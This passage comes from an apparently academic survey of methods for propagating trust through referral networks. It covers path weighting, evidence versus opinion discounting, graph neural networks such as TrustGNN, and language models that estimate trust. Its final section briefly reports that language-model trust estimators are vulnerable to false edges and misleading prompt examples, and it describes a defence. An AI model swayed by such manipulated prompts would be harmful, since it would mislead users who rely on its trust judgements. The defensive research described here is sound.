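Merging seems to help, since the same enemy rule had an error of 0.336 in Victor's test with single paths, though the samples differ. The choice of merging method matters much less. For people who know each other very well, neighbouring labels such as "generally" and "highly" are 0.5 apart on this scale. The best and worst errors in the table differ by about a hundredth of that, although Verbiest and colleagues found the gains from weighting by length statistically significant.

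The weights give a better idea of how much to rely on longer paths. Verbiest and colleagues first weighted each path by 1 divided by its length. With two paths of two edges and nine of three, each short path got a weight of 1/8 and each long one 1/12, so the long paths together had three quarters of the total weight. Raising the length to a power above 1 before dividing shifts weight toward the short paths. For a plain weighted average, a power of about 10 worked best, which makes a two-edge path count about 58 times as much as a three-edge path.

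This seems to contradict Hang and colleagues, who got better results from using all the paths than from using only the shortest. A finding by Verbiest and colleagues may explain the difference. Adding longer paths reduced large errors when there was only one shortest path, but ignoring them worked better when there were several. FilmTrust has only 2.3 edges per user, compared with 6.8 in CouchSurfing, so a search in FilmTrust often needs the longer paths. CertProp also discounts trust at each step of a path, whereas the minimum passes it undiminished through any number of equally trusted people.

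### Tests without a right answer

Škorić and colleagues doubt that experiments can prove which method is correct, because the reputation problem has no known solution to compare against. They instead ask whether a method's results make sense and whether it is practical.

To check the first, they built small networks where the outcome should be obvious. In the network whose first two referrers are mediocre, they raised the witness's bad experiences from 90 to 900. Under evidence discounting, the bad evidence reaching the asking agent rose tenfold, from 37.5 to 375 experiences. Under opinion discounting, with one edge deleted to avoid double counting, it rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. They count this small increase against opinion discounting, although the ceiling on a doubtful referrer is also supposed to have this effect.

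A relative of EigenTrust that stores no uncertainty gave the provider a score of only 0.501 out of 1 on the network with 10,000 good experiences on every edge. It treats two agents that have never met as neutral toward each other, and in a sparse network these neutral values outweigh the good experiences.

They tested practicality on the Tribler data, where the evidence at least records behaviour. They counted data a user uploaded as good and data a user downloaded as bad. Evidence discounting spread far more evidence through the network than opinion discounting did, and they prefer it for that reason. But they hid no edges and made no predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the extra evidence made anyone's judgement more accurate. Most users ended up with about the same amount of evidence on any given user, so after enough rounds their personal views of that user may differ little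 in how much evidence supports them.

### Models that learn how trust spreads

Researchers increasingly train models on part of a network and test them on the rest. Song and Barber list about half a dozen such models from 2019 to 2024. The oldest, PTP-MF, gives each user two lists of numbers, one for how readily the user trusts others and one for how others see the user. It can therefore learn that a user is a cautious rater, which the concatenation rules cannot represent.

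Later models use graph neural networks. *TrustGNN*, by Huo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *TrustGNN*, follows the logic of concatenation and aggregation most closely:

1. Each user gets a list of complex numbers, which the model adjusts during training.
2. Each trust level, such as "apprentice" or "master", gets a list of rotations. To send information along an edge, the model rotates the user's numbers by the rotations for that level.
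3. Along a chain, the model applies the rotations one after another. This takes the place of concatenation.
4. The model learns how much weight each type of chain deserves, and uses these weights to merge the information that reaches a user. This takes the place of aggregation.
5. A final layer compares the numbers for A and X and predicts A's trust level.

If the rotations for two trust levels turn a number by 30 and 10 degrees, a chain of the two turns it by 40. A rotation never shrinks a number, so the model doesn't force trust to fade with distance. It learns how much weight to give each type of chain and ignores chains beyond a preset length. Huo and colleagues found that the model clearly outperformed earlier methods on Advogato and PGP.

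A model trained on thousands of ratings from the same network would be expected to score better in this test, because it can learn which trust levels are common and who gives them out freely. Neither has much to do with how trust propagates. Such a model also needs someone to collect much of the network in one place, which referral networks were meant to avoid. Song and Barber add that graph neural networks are hard to interpret and perform worse when data are sparse. Even a newcomer with two acquaintances can apply CertProp.

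The data are old. The public datasets in a 2026 survey include Advogato and a PGP network with the same 317,979 edges that Hang and colleagues used in 2008.

### Language models

A language model can also estimate trust without training on the network. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) first tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on five properties of trust, including whether it passes along a chain and how several chains combine. They generated artificial networks and asked questions about them, using nine prompt wordings. The best combinations of model and prompt answered more than 97% of the questions correctly on every property, though larger networks and longer time spans made the questions harder.

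They then tested the best combinations on five real networks against ten other methods. The whole network would not fit in a prompt, so the model saw only the part within a few steps of A and X, with recent edges given priority. The results depended on how much training data the other methods had:

- The language models beat the methods that don't learn from data. These include OpinionWalk, which uses discounting and combination operators from a version of subjective logic.
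- With plenty of known edges to train on, the best trained models beat the language models.
- With few known edges, the language models did better than all the existing methods.

The third case resembles that of an agent that has just joined a market. But the language models cost much more to run than an operator. GPT-5, the newest one tested, is also no longer a leading model, so the gap between the language models and the trained models may have changed.

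Language models can also be the agents that do the trusting. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent in a team keeps counts of its own good and bad experiences with every other agent. It then adds the counts that its peers report from first-hand experience, multiplied by a weight ω:

x ← x + ω·x′, y ← y + ω·y′

This method discounts evidence and then adds it. Using only first-hand counts keeps rumors from circulating, as in Yu and Singh's design. The paper argues that the weighting lets testimony adjust an agent's own experience without overwhelming it. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that, since a fixed weight doesn't limit the counts a peer can report. The main comparisons used only five identically configured agents, so they are weak evidence about long referral chains or agents with different aims.

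### Dishonest users

Few of these experiments included anyone trying to cheat, and Hang and colleagues left resistance to attacks for future work. Attackers could change the ranking of the methods. Counting every path gave the best results on FilmTrust, but an attacker can create extra paths with false identities. Selection gave worse predictions there, but an attacker gains nothing under selection by adding routes to the same witness.

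Wang and colleagues tested attacks on their language models and found them vulnerable to false edges in the network and to misleading examples in the prompt. Their proposed defence adds examples of attacks to the prompt, filters edges by time and corrects inconsistent answers. It recovered up to 29.08% of performance. Unlike with an operator, an attacker can target a language model's instructions as well as its evidence.
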